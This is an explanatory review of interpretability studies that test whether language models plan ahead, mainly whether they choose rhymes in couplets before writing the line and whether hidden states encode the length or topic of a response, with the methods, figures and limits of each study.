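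Nainani and colleagues also tested a rhyme that other researchers had used to demonstrate planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model from Anthropic. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the instruction-tuned Gemma model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met both criteria at any point in the line, and features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model seemed to produce "habit" by combining features that respond to sounds such as "/t/" with others related to compulsion, as in "had to grab".

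This result comes from one couplet by one small model. The criteria also test for features that promote a particular word, so a model that had selected a rhyming sound but not yet the word "habit" might not meet them.

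## Rhyming couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gemma seemed to improvise when completing the carrot couplet, but the experiment that the couplet comes from gave the opposite result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

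The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense after a line about a carrot. A model could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" and only then choosing a word that fits both the rhyme and the subject. Or it could pick "rabbit" before starting the line and choose the other words to lead up to it. Either method could produce the same couplet, so the researchers had to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

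Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected to see two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word. Like the experiment on the choice between "a" and "an", this one tests for a goal representation, but the goal is seven words away instead of two.

### Two candidates at the line break

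Lindsey and colleagues built a feature circuit by working backwards from the output "rabbit", the same approach Hanna and Ameisen used. Lindsey's team used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature in one layer can feed directly into any later layer.

Important parts of the circuit were at the line break between the two lines, which is itself a token. Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At the end of that line, the "rabbit" features activated features that make the model output "rabbit". The full circuit also had features promoting words with an "ab" sound, matching "grab".

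The researchers found "habit" as well as "rabbit". "Habit" has no particular connection with carrots, so it was more likely there because it rhymes with "grab it". "Rabbit" alone could have reflected the topic, since a carrot might bring rabbits to mind even without the rhyme.

Lindsey and colleagues often found that the model stores information on line breaks and punctuation, so this location is not especially odd. For example, features for harmful requests tend to be active on the line breaks that follow a user's message.

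### Removing "rabbit" and inserting "green"

The circuit describes a network in which transcoder features replace parts of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers changed the features at the line break in the real model and had it write the second line again. They took 500 samples in each experiment to estimate how often each ending appeared.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", a word they had found the model planning in another poem. That feature responds to the word "green" in many settings, including misspellings. The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

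The loss of the rhyme is hard to reconcile with improvisation. "Grab it" was still available to the model at the end of the line, so a model that selected its rhyme only then should have produced one. Instead, the final word reflected the altered state at the line break.

To test whether a strong enough push towards "green" would make the model write that word wherever it was applied, Lindsey and colleagues repeated the intervention at each token in turn and measured the probability of the final word. It had an effect only at the line break, the one place where the planning features are normally active. The model therefore seems to store the word there and retrieve it when needed. The circuit here, like those for "an", leaves out how attention is computed, so it can't explain the retrieval.

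The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once per poem, that is 35 successes out of 50. The model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

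### How the planned word changes the line

To check whether the word the model had ready at the line break affected the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second circuit, this time for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which normally respond just before phrases such as "like a", and those made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to a construction that suited "habit".

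These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The "rabbit" features at the line break show forward planning, because they cause the word to appear seven words later. They also help produce "like", which starts a comparison that an animal can complete, and this is backward planning. Stored phrases are a less likely explanation here than for "an accountant", because "like a starving rabbit" is not a stock expression.

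The preparation may be limited, though. Lindsey and colleagues print four of the successful poems, and in three of them the model joins "green" to another adjective with "and". The line about a bot named Claude becomes "who tried to be helpful and green". Three of the four "rabbit" lines use a comparison, such as "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Almost any adjective could follow "helpful and", and almost any animal could follow "chat like a". The model has made room for the right kind of word but hasn't built the line's meaning around it. Four examples chosen by the researchers can't show how typical this is, and the model may have had few better options with an unsuitable word forced on it.

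One of those four "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare". The feature may therefore represent the animal more than the word. If so, the model picks the exact wording later. This would still count as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which allows the goal to be a concept.

The experiment provides less evidence about myopic computation. A planned "rabbit" probably does little to help predict "His", the first word of the line, so the features look like pre-caching, though circuit sharing could also have contributed.

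### How much the experiment can support

The replacement network only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the simplified diagrams leave out most of what it contains. In the poem, for example, one feature in a late layer typically activates just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Anthropic also warns that some of the mechanisms its researchers see may be artifacts of their tools.

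The interventions avoid much of this problem because the researchers ran them on the real model and looked at its output. The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to match the results. However, they suppressed each feature by pushing it below zero. This is a stronger intervention than Hanna and Ameisen's, which switched features off, and it could exaggerate how much the model depends on the feature. The test at other positions rules out a general effect of the push, but it doesn't show what switching the feature off would do.

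It is also unclear how often the model plans when researchers don't intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate doesn't show how often the model plans on its own, because it covers only words that the researchers inserted. The second explanation is plausible because *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, although they often identify a rhyme early.

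The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools" and present them as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms exist elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. A single well-tested case like the poem is still enough to refute the claim that language models never plan.

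Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it. Readers can explore the published circuits through an interactive display, but they can't test new poems or repeat the interventions. Researchers can apply the method to an open model, but training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on a high-end processor, even for a model of modest size. Anthropic also says that a person needs several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

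### Planned words in newer Claude models

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers found signs of planned rhymes in newer models using two other methods. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, they calculated

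J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the hidden state at that layer and position t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same or a later position t′. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. Each derivative measures how a small change in the first state would alter the second. Multiplying a hidden state by J gives an estimate of its typical effect on the last layer, which the researchers convert into a score for every token in the usual way. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say a word from the use that one particular text makes of it.

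The lens also provides a vector v for each token, so researchers can exchange one word for another. If a hidden state contains an amount a of the "fight" vector and an amount b of the "light" vector, the altered state is

h′ = h + (b − a) × v_fight + (a − b) × v_light.

A state with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light", and nothing else in it would change.

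Gurnee and colleagues, whose default model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, illustrated this with the first line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already ranked "fight" highly, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

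This is a smaller intervention than inserting "green", because "light" also rhymes with "night" and the model might well have picked it unaided. In other respects the evidence is weaker than it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers made the exchange at every token position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on a word stored at the line break. They describe a change in the word immediately before the rhyme, and "morning light" is a familiar phrase that the model could have stored whole. The couplet is also a single example. Their systematic tests of such exchanges used factual questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In those tests, an exchange produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

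In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write sonnets. At each position, they removed the ten words most strongly represented according to the lens, except any that the model was likely to write next. Its sonnets were then much worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model they had left unaltered, but its performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Writing a sonnet evidently depends on words that the model represents internally but isn't about to write. These could include planned rhymes, but they could equally concern the poem's subject or mood, so the drop in quality doesn't measure planning.

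Failing to find a planned word with the lens would be weak evidence that the model had no plan. The lens can detect only single-token words, and what it detects accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues also found that Claude could break lines of prose at about the right width while the lens detected no numbers, though the model must have been tracking length.

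The other method translates hidden states into English sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.) introduced it in May 2026. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet, and the translations describe a plan to end with "rabbit" before the model writes the word.

A translation is easier to understand than a circuit, but like a probe it can't establish that the model uses the plan. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer they come from, and recommends checking them independently before treating them as findings. The "rabbit" ending in this example also suggests the carrot couplet, which had been public since March 2025. If it was in Opus 4.6's training data, the model could have been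 recalling the line, and having the last word of a memorised line ready is much less impressive than choosing a rhyme for a new one.

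## Rhyming couplets in open models

Three studies from 2026 tested open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on rhyming couplets and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call latent planning a universal mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models they tested rarely prepared for a rhyme while writing the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores its planned word at the line break. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models and found only one that uses a rhyme stored there.

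A model can rhyme without planning. The last word of the first line stays in the text, so the model can write most of the second line without regard to rhyme, detect that the line is about to end, and only then use attention to retrieve the sound it has to match. By then, the words already written may leave no room for a natural rhyme. But so many words end in a common sound such as "-ight" that a model can usually find one that fits.

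### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found this look-back method in Qwen3. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the couplets were unlikely to be in the training data. Five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then wrote second lines. The largest of the five produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page".

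For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the researchers built a feature circuit by working backwards from the rhyming word. In one couplet, the 14-billion-parameter model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At "stayed", some features marked the end of a line of poetry and others represented the sounds in "-ayed". There was little sign of a plan when the model started the second line. Partway through, features that usually respond just before the end of a line became active. They directed attention back to "stayed", which brought the "-ayed" sound into the second line and led to "laid".

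Because the circuits leave out how attention is computed, Hanna and Ameisen also changed the features in the models themselves. When they strengthened the near-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Some lines contained several rhymes, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they made the same features negative, these models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had always rhymed before. Making the end-of-line features negative at the end of the first line reduced rhyming similarly.

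The researchers also identified the five attention heads most affected by the near-end features. An attention head is one of several units in a layer, each of which weights earlier positions differently. When they stopped these heads from attending to the end of the first line, the models again rhymed much less often, though the drop was smaller than from suppressing the features.

This is strong evidence that the larger Qwen3 models look back for the rhyme. But a model that looks back could still be planning if the retrieved sound also influences the words before the rhyme. To test for that, researchers have to change the rhyme and see whether the words before it change too.

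### Changing the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3, then added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers' rule for finding rhyme features misses some of them, so the intervention may have left part of the original rhyme in place.

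Maar and colleagues changed the whole hidden state instead of selected features. They worked with ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and the same 23 models that they had tested on "a" and "an". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of them to calculate the steering vectors and 20 for testing. For one layer and one token position, the vector is

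s = 1.5 × (average h over lines with the new rhyme − average h over lines with the old rhyme),

where h is the hidden state there. Suppose that one of the numbers in h averages 0.4 for lines ending in "-ick" and 2.0 for lines ending in "-ain". Steering from "-ick" to "-ain" adds 1.5 × 1.6, or 2.4, so a typical value of 0.4 becomes 2.8. This overshoots the "-ain" average on purpose, because the researchers found that a somewhat larger push gave more consistent results.

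They added the vector at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Each model wrote the second line 50 times for every test line. When steered at the best layer and position, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. The exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly to begin with.

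Steering often changed more than the last word. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In a couplet by Gemma3 27B, the effect started earlier, at the second word of the second line, where the most probable word after "Now" changed from "it" to "all".

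Hanna and Ameisen also found changes before the rhyme. They counted how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged, then did the same for unsteered lines sampled at random. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the steered lines diverged sooner than the randomly sampled ones. In the two smallest models, they diverged no sooner.

Neither result proves that the new words set up the new rhyme. Steering could disturb the wording without directing it toward any particular ending.

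### Writing the last word again

To test whether the model prepares for the rhyme, both teams removed the last word of the second line and had the model write it again. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and turned off the steering, so only the rest of the second line could lead the model back to the rhyme.

In every model, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the regenerated words belonged to each of the other nine families. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, which a shared topic can't easily explain.

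Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme. They gave the model either its original second line or the one it had written under steering, each without the last word. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often after it. Overall, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, although the larger models did slightly better with the steered line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show little backward planning.

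The bird's-wing couplet shows how these tests could give different results for the same line. With the first line removed, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" still leads naturally to "light", so Maar and colleagues would count the line as evidence of backward planning. In the other test, the model might also be given "Soaring above where true joy will" while still being steered towards "-ight", and it could end that line with "ignite". Both versions would then reach the new rhyme, even though only the steered words led to it on their own.

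Hanna and Ameisen's test can therefore miss preparation if the steering is strong enough to produce the rhyme from almost any line. Maar and colleagues' test avoids this problem and comes closer to the definition of backward planning, but it is easy to pass. A line can pass by raising the chance of a rhyme only slightly, even if the model could have rhymed just as well without that help.

In a second comparison, Hanna and Ameisen turned off the steering and measured how often the model returned to the original rhyme. It did so nearly 100% of the time after its original words and about 60% of the time after the steered words. The first figure is too high to be a fair baseline, so the gap is weaker evidence of preparation than it looks. They had included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, and a model that takes the most probable token at each step tends to repeat its earlier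 choice when it receives the same text.

### How early the preparation starts

Removing only the last word can't show when the model began to prepare for it. Suppose a model writes the second line without regard to rhyme until the last three words, then uses the first line to choose "in the night". With "night" removed, "in the" still makes that word more likely, so the model would pass Maar and colleagues' test even though it wrote most of the line without a planned ending.

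Their own analysis of Gemma2 9B suggests that something like this happens. They found two attention heads that read the steered information. Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they make a significant difference only at certain points, usually towards the end.

To measure how much these two heads contribute, the researchers ran the model without steering but gave the heads the outputs they would have had under steering. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The model continues with "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. The researchers compared the scores for "every" and "sun", where a difference of d makes one word e^d times as probable as the other.

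| Condition | Score for "sun" minus score for "every" | More probable word |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 | "every", by about 13 times |
| Only the two heads changed | 4.61 | "sun", by about 100 times |
| Full steering | 5.48 | "sun", by about 240 times |

The two heads recover 89% of the effect of steering ((4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60)). In the other three couplets they recover 59%, 66% and 93%, although in one of these the original continuation remains more probable. The researchers chose places where steering had a large effect, so these four couplets can't show how often the two heads are this important.

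The point where the lines diverge also varies. In the brick couplet, they diverge one word before the original rhyme. In the bird's-wing couplet, they diverge right after "Soaring above", four words before "sing". The bird's-wing couplet is harder to explain by the model retrieving the rhyme only near the end of the line, because the heads retrieve it early enough to change most of the line. This leaves the model several words to prepare for the rhyme.

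Hanna and Ameisen found hints of preparation over shorter distances. In a small minority of the couplets by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They then strengthened such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one continuation, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". But even in the largest model, only 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and adapted the preceding words to suit it. The results also varied with how much they strengthened the features. Hanna and Ameisen regard this as a sign that planning over short phrases may be starting to emerge, but they say the role of these features is still uncertain.

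### What the line break contains

Most open models don't seem to use the line break the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, typically in the earlier layers, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

One feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words rhyming with "night". It also tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still to come, but not at the break after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to line breaks this way, which is consistent with the failure of steering in that model.

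Even in Gemma3 27B, the rhyme can come from either the last word of the first line or the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to both, the model rhymed poorly. It could still rhyme when they blocked only one, but its second lines led to the rhyme most often when both were available.

Ma and Rui compared the information probes can detect at the line break with the information the model uses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then had each model write its own second lines. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. The probes did much better on couplets than on ordinary text, where predicting eight tokens ahead was no more accurate than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe also clearly outperformed a probe at the first token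 of the second line, so information about the rhyme seems to be concentrated at the line break.

They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They sampled 20 completions for each of five pairs. The table gives the percentage of completions that took the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the state in every layer at once.

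| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma 3 27B is the only model in which the line break has a clear effect. Replacing a single layer there changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors and far more prompts, and the new rhyme appeared in 85% to 95% of completions across layers 30 to 40. The other two models they steered, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, still didn't respond at the line break. Their results for Gemma 3 27B agree with those of Maar and colleagues, but Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B.

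In Gemma 3 27B, changing the last word is very effective in early layers but much less so after about layer 30, where changing the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui infer that the model copies the rhyme to the line break around that layer and mostly reads it from there afterwards. They traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the other first line, the rhyme changed in 46% of completions.

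In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This gave the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90% figure is imprecise because it too comes from only five prompt pairs.

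Size alone doesn't explain why Gemma 3 27B behaves differently, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large. The way the models divide text into tokens doesn't explain it either. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens while the other families combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models do the same and show no effect.

A model may also read the rhyme at the line break even if changing it there has no effect. Ma and Rui left the first line's last word unchanged, so the model received two conflicting rhymes. A model that reads both positions but gives the last word more weight would give the same result as one that reads only the last word. Blocking attention to the last word would help separate these cases, but Maar and colleagues report doing this only for Gemma3 27B.

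*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) later found the same pattern in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the entire hidden state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Steering with features for a rhyming word had an effect at one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme, where the features can affect the next word directly. Random features also had their greatest effect there. An effect at a single position is therefore not enough to show planning, and it matters that the effective position in Claude 3.5 Haiku came several words before the rhyme.

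When Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break instead, the word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin takes these results to limit how far the Claude finding generalises to small models, not to refute it.

### A plan, or the word to rhyme with

If someone edits "fright" to "fear" at the end of the first line, any model that can rhyme will tend to rhyme the second line with "fear" instead, even if it improvises. Replacing the hidden state at that word in an early layer has much the same effect as editing the text. In one example, Ma and Rui replaced the layer 1 state at "bliss", the last word of the first line, with the state for "joy", and the second line ended with "became a toy".

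Contrary to Maar and colleagues' reasoning, changing an earlier position could predictably alter the later rhyme even if that position held no planning representation. It may simply hold the word that the second line has to rhyme with. Their definition of forward planning also makes it hard to distinguish planning from storing that earlier word, because it requires a representation of some property of the later word, and a rhyming sound such as "-ight" is a property of both words.

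The same objection applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report. They changed rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, and they report that the model retrieves these sounds near the end of the second. A model that does this needs the sound to choose a rhyme, but it doesn't have to choose the rhyme in advance.

Changing the model's state at the line break provides better evidence because the original word is still in the text. If the model follows the altered state, it must be using something it stored after reading that word. But it could have stored only the word's sound, without choosing an ending. Ma and Rui also raise the possibility that the model doesn't normally read the rhyme from the line break, and that the information there matters only when researchers insert a different version.

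A representation of one particular ending word would be stronger evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues looked for this by steering models towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so information about sound alone couldn't favour either. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, a weaker effect than steering towards whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. By contrast, injecting "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku made it write a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

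### The claims that hold up

All three studies support the claim that, in all but the weakest models, information at the end of the first line controls a rhyme several words later. This rules out a rule based only on the last two or three words. It doesn't show that the model plans, because the model could produce the same rhyme by looking back at the first line late in the second.

Gemma3 27B stores the rhyme at the line break, and Gemma2 9B probably does too, but this isn't a general feature of open models. Hanna and Ameisen's results don't conflict with this, since they didn't compare the line break with the last word. Ma and Rui's probes are another example of probes reading information that a model doesn't seem to use.

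The evidence conflicts mainly on backward planning. Maar's and Hanna's teams agree that steering changes some of the words before the rhyme, at least in larger models, but they disagree about whether those words help the rhyme to fit. Ma and Rui's study can't resolve this disagreement, because its prompts supplied the first three words of the second line and it measured only the rhyme. The evidence for preparation is strongest over the last few words, though in occasional lines, such as the one about the bird, preparation seems to start earlier.

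The word "universal" is therefore too strong unless a stored rhyme sound counts as a plan. None of the three studies shows that open models generally choose a particular ending before starting the line. The improvised "habit" that Nainani and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B is consistent with these findings.

A more informative regeneration test would cut the second line earlier, keeping only its first three words. Researchers could then hide the first line and count how often the model still reached the original rhyme. If it did so more often than after the opening words of lines steered towards other rhymes, the model must have started preparing for the rhyme almost as soon as the line began.

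## Whether the length, topic and structure of a response are set in advance

Before it writes the first word, a model might plan larger features of a response than the last word of a couplet, such as its length, topic and order of points. Most of the evidence that models do so comes from reading their hidden states, and it can be interpreted in several ways. The hidden states may reflect a property that the prompt already implies, as a request for a 50-word summary implies a short response. They may instead favour one outcome where the prompt seems to leave several open, which would suggest that the model has settled the matter itself. Even then, the model may not use that state when it writes, as forward planning requires.

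When a model always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines every word of the response, and therefore its length, topic and structure. Anyone with a copy of the model could find these out by running it. The question is then how much of the response the model has worked out by the time it starts writing.

### A few tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined how much information a single hidden state contains about the tokens after the next one. The researchers used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New", then "York" and "City". The hidden state at "in" has to help produce "New", and the researchers tried to recover "York" and "City" from it too.

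The most successful method moved the hidden state into a second run of GPT-J with an unrelated prompt and checked what the model then predicted. This prompt consisted of ten artificial tokens, rather than words, trained to bring out as much information as possible. With hidden states from the middle layers, the method recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model. For names of several tokens, the figure was 44%, falling to 42% and 37% for the two tokens after that, the furthest ahead the method was tested.

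The 48% is less impressive than it looks because, according to the researchers' equations, the second run also receives the tokens in between, so it predicts "York" from the hidden state together with "New". Simpler methods that had only the hidden state were right about a quarter of the time. The researchers also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text, where the main method works best. It was right 95% of the time where GPT-J was at least 90% confident of its next token, but only 26% of the time where that confidence was below 30%.

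### Six properties of a coming response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked much further ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They saved the hidden states at the end of each prompt and trained small networks, called probes, to predict six properties of the response that followed. For each property, the last column of the table gives a possible clue in the prompt that a probe could pick up even if the model had no plan.

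| Property | Task | Possible clue in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question | How broad the question is |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem | How complicated the problem is |
| Choice of animal | Add a sentence that introduces an animal to a story | Where the story takes place |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which option is correct |
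| Whether the answer is right | Analyse a hard question, then choose | How hard the question is |
| Whether the model's verdict fits the facts | Discuss a statement, then take a side | How obscure the statement is |

The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for four animals and 20% for five answer options. Probes trained on one set of prompts also beat the baseline on another, such as a different set of maths problems. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

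Beating random guessing is weak evidence of planning, though, because a probe could do it using hidden states that only encode the prompt. A predictor trained on the prompt's words alone would be a fairer comparison, but Dong and colleagues don't report one. They also find that probes do better on larger models of the same family, but that may only be because larger models represent the prompt better.

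Two of the properties are also unlikely to be plans. Dong and colleagues call the fifth property "answer confidence", but they recorded whether the answer was correct. A model that is about to get a medical question wrong isn't planning to give a wrong answer. The probe has more likely learned to recognise hard questions, which is useful but isn't evidence of a goal.

To get more data, the researchers also cut some responses off a few tokens before the animal or the answer appeared and used the hidden states from that point, rather than from before the first word. By then the response may contain clues. In one of their examples the animal is "a chatty parrot", and "chatty" already narrows the choice.

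Dong and colleagues also probed for the animal and the correctness of the answer throughout the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as an initial outline, a stretch of word-by-word writing, and then a return to the plan. The dip is compatible with a plan, because a model could store its choice at an early position and retrieve it later through attention, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with a rhyme. But we would also expect this pattern if the probes relied on clues in the prompt at first and on clues in the response later.

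Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. The researchers take this to mean that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. However, they compared each estimate with an answer from a separate run in which the prompt did not ask for an estimate, so the change of prompt could account for part of the error.

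### Swapping the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information about the choice of animal that such a probe detects. They gave several models the first sentences of about 1,000 children's stories, with the same instruction that Dong and colleagues had used, and kept the stories that led to one of the four most common animals. Probes on Llama 3 8B reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect), close to the original result. They scored about as well at every layer after the first. This fits the idea that the probes detect a clue in the story's wording at least as well as the idea that they detect a decision, which would probably take more layers to form. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models scored near 0.6, and those on the others scored below 0.5.

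The researchers then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They ran the first prompt but replaced the hidden states at its last token, in every layer, with those from the second. If those states already contained the choice of animal and the model used it later, the first story should have switched to the second story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and in more than 70% the animal didn't change. The replacement had the largest effect on Llama 3 8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also used.

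Some of those matches may be accidental. If the swap only disturbed the sentence, and the model then picked at random from the other three common animals, a third of the changes would match the second story by chance.

Hanna and Ameisen also point out that little in each sentence leads up to the animal. In one, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. Many animals are small and curious, so even a model that had chosen the fox early would not meet the condition for backward planning.

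The swap does not rule out every early choice, because it changed only one position and the model could still read the rest of the prompt. The model may have worked out the animal again from the story, or retrieved a choice stored at an earlier word. Replacing the hidden states at every position would not help, because that would amount to running the second prompt. A better test would also block attention to the story's first sentence, so that the last token became the main source of information about the animal. If the animal then followed the swapped state, that would show the model can use what is stored there, though it might normally reread the story instead. Maar and colleagues used this kind of blocking to study rhyme.

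The experiments with animals do not settle the question for length, number of steps and the other properties. Dong and colleagues name the causal question as a primary challenge for later work.

### Rebuilding the next paragraph

A related method removes all the text and keeps only the hidden state. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the line break between two paragraphs. The paper extends 2024 work by Pochinkov and other colleagues. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, that work found that tokens where a text changes subject may encode information about the next paragraph.

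The researchers had Llama 3.2 3B write texts in response to a wide range of prompts and saved its hidden states at the paragraph breaks. They then gave the same model a context containing little more than a line break, replaced the hidden states at that line break with the saved ones, and had the model write up to 128 tokens. In a second method, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the vectors that another program uses to represent passages, and had that program turn the resulting vectors into text.

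The table compares the results with the paragraph the model actually wrote. The similarity score is 1 when two texts have the same representation in a separate language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the subjects were at least related.

| How the text was produced | Average similarity | Related subject or closer |
|---|---|---|
| From an empty context | 0.20 | 4% |
| From the hidden state, moved to an empty context | 0.43 | 43% |
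| From the hidden state, through the linear map | 0.55 | 76% |
| From the full text, written a second time | 0.82 | 99% |

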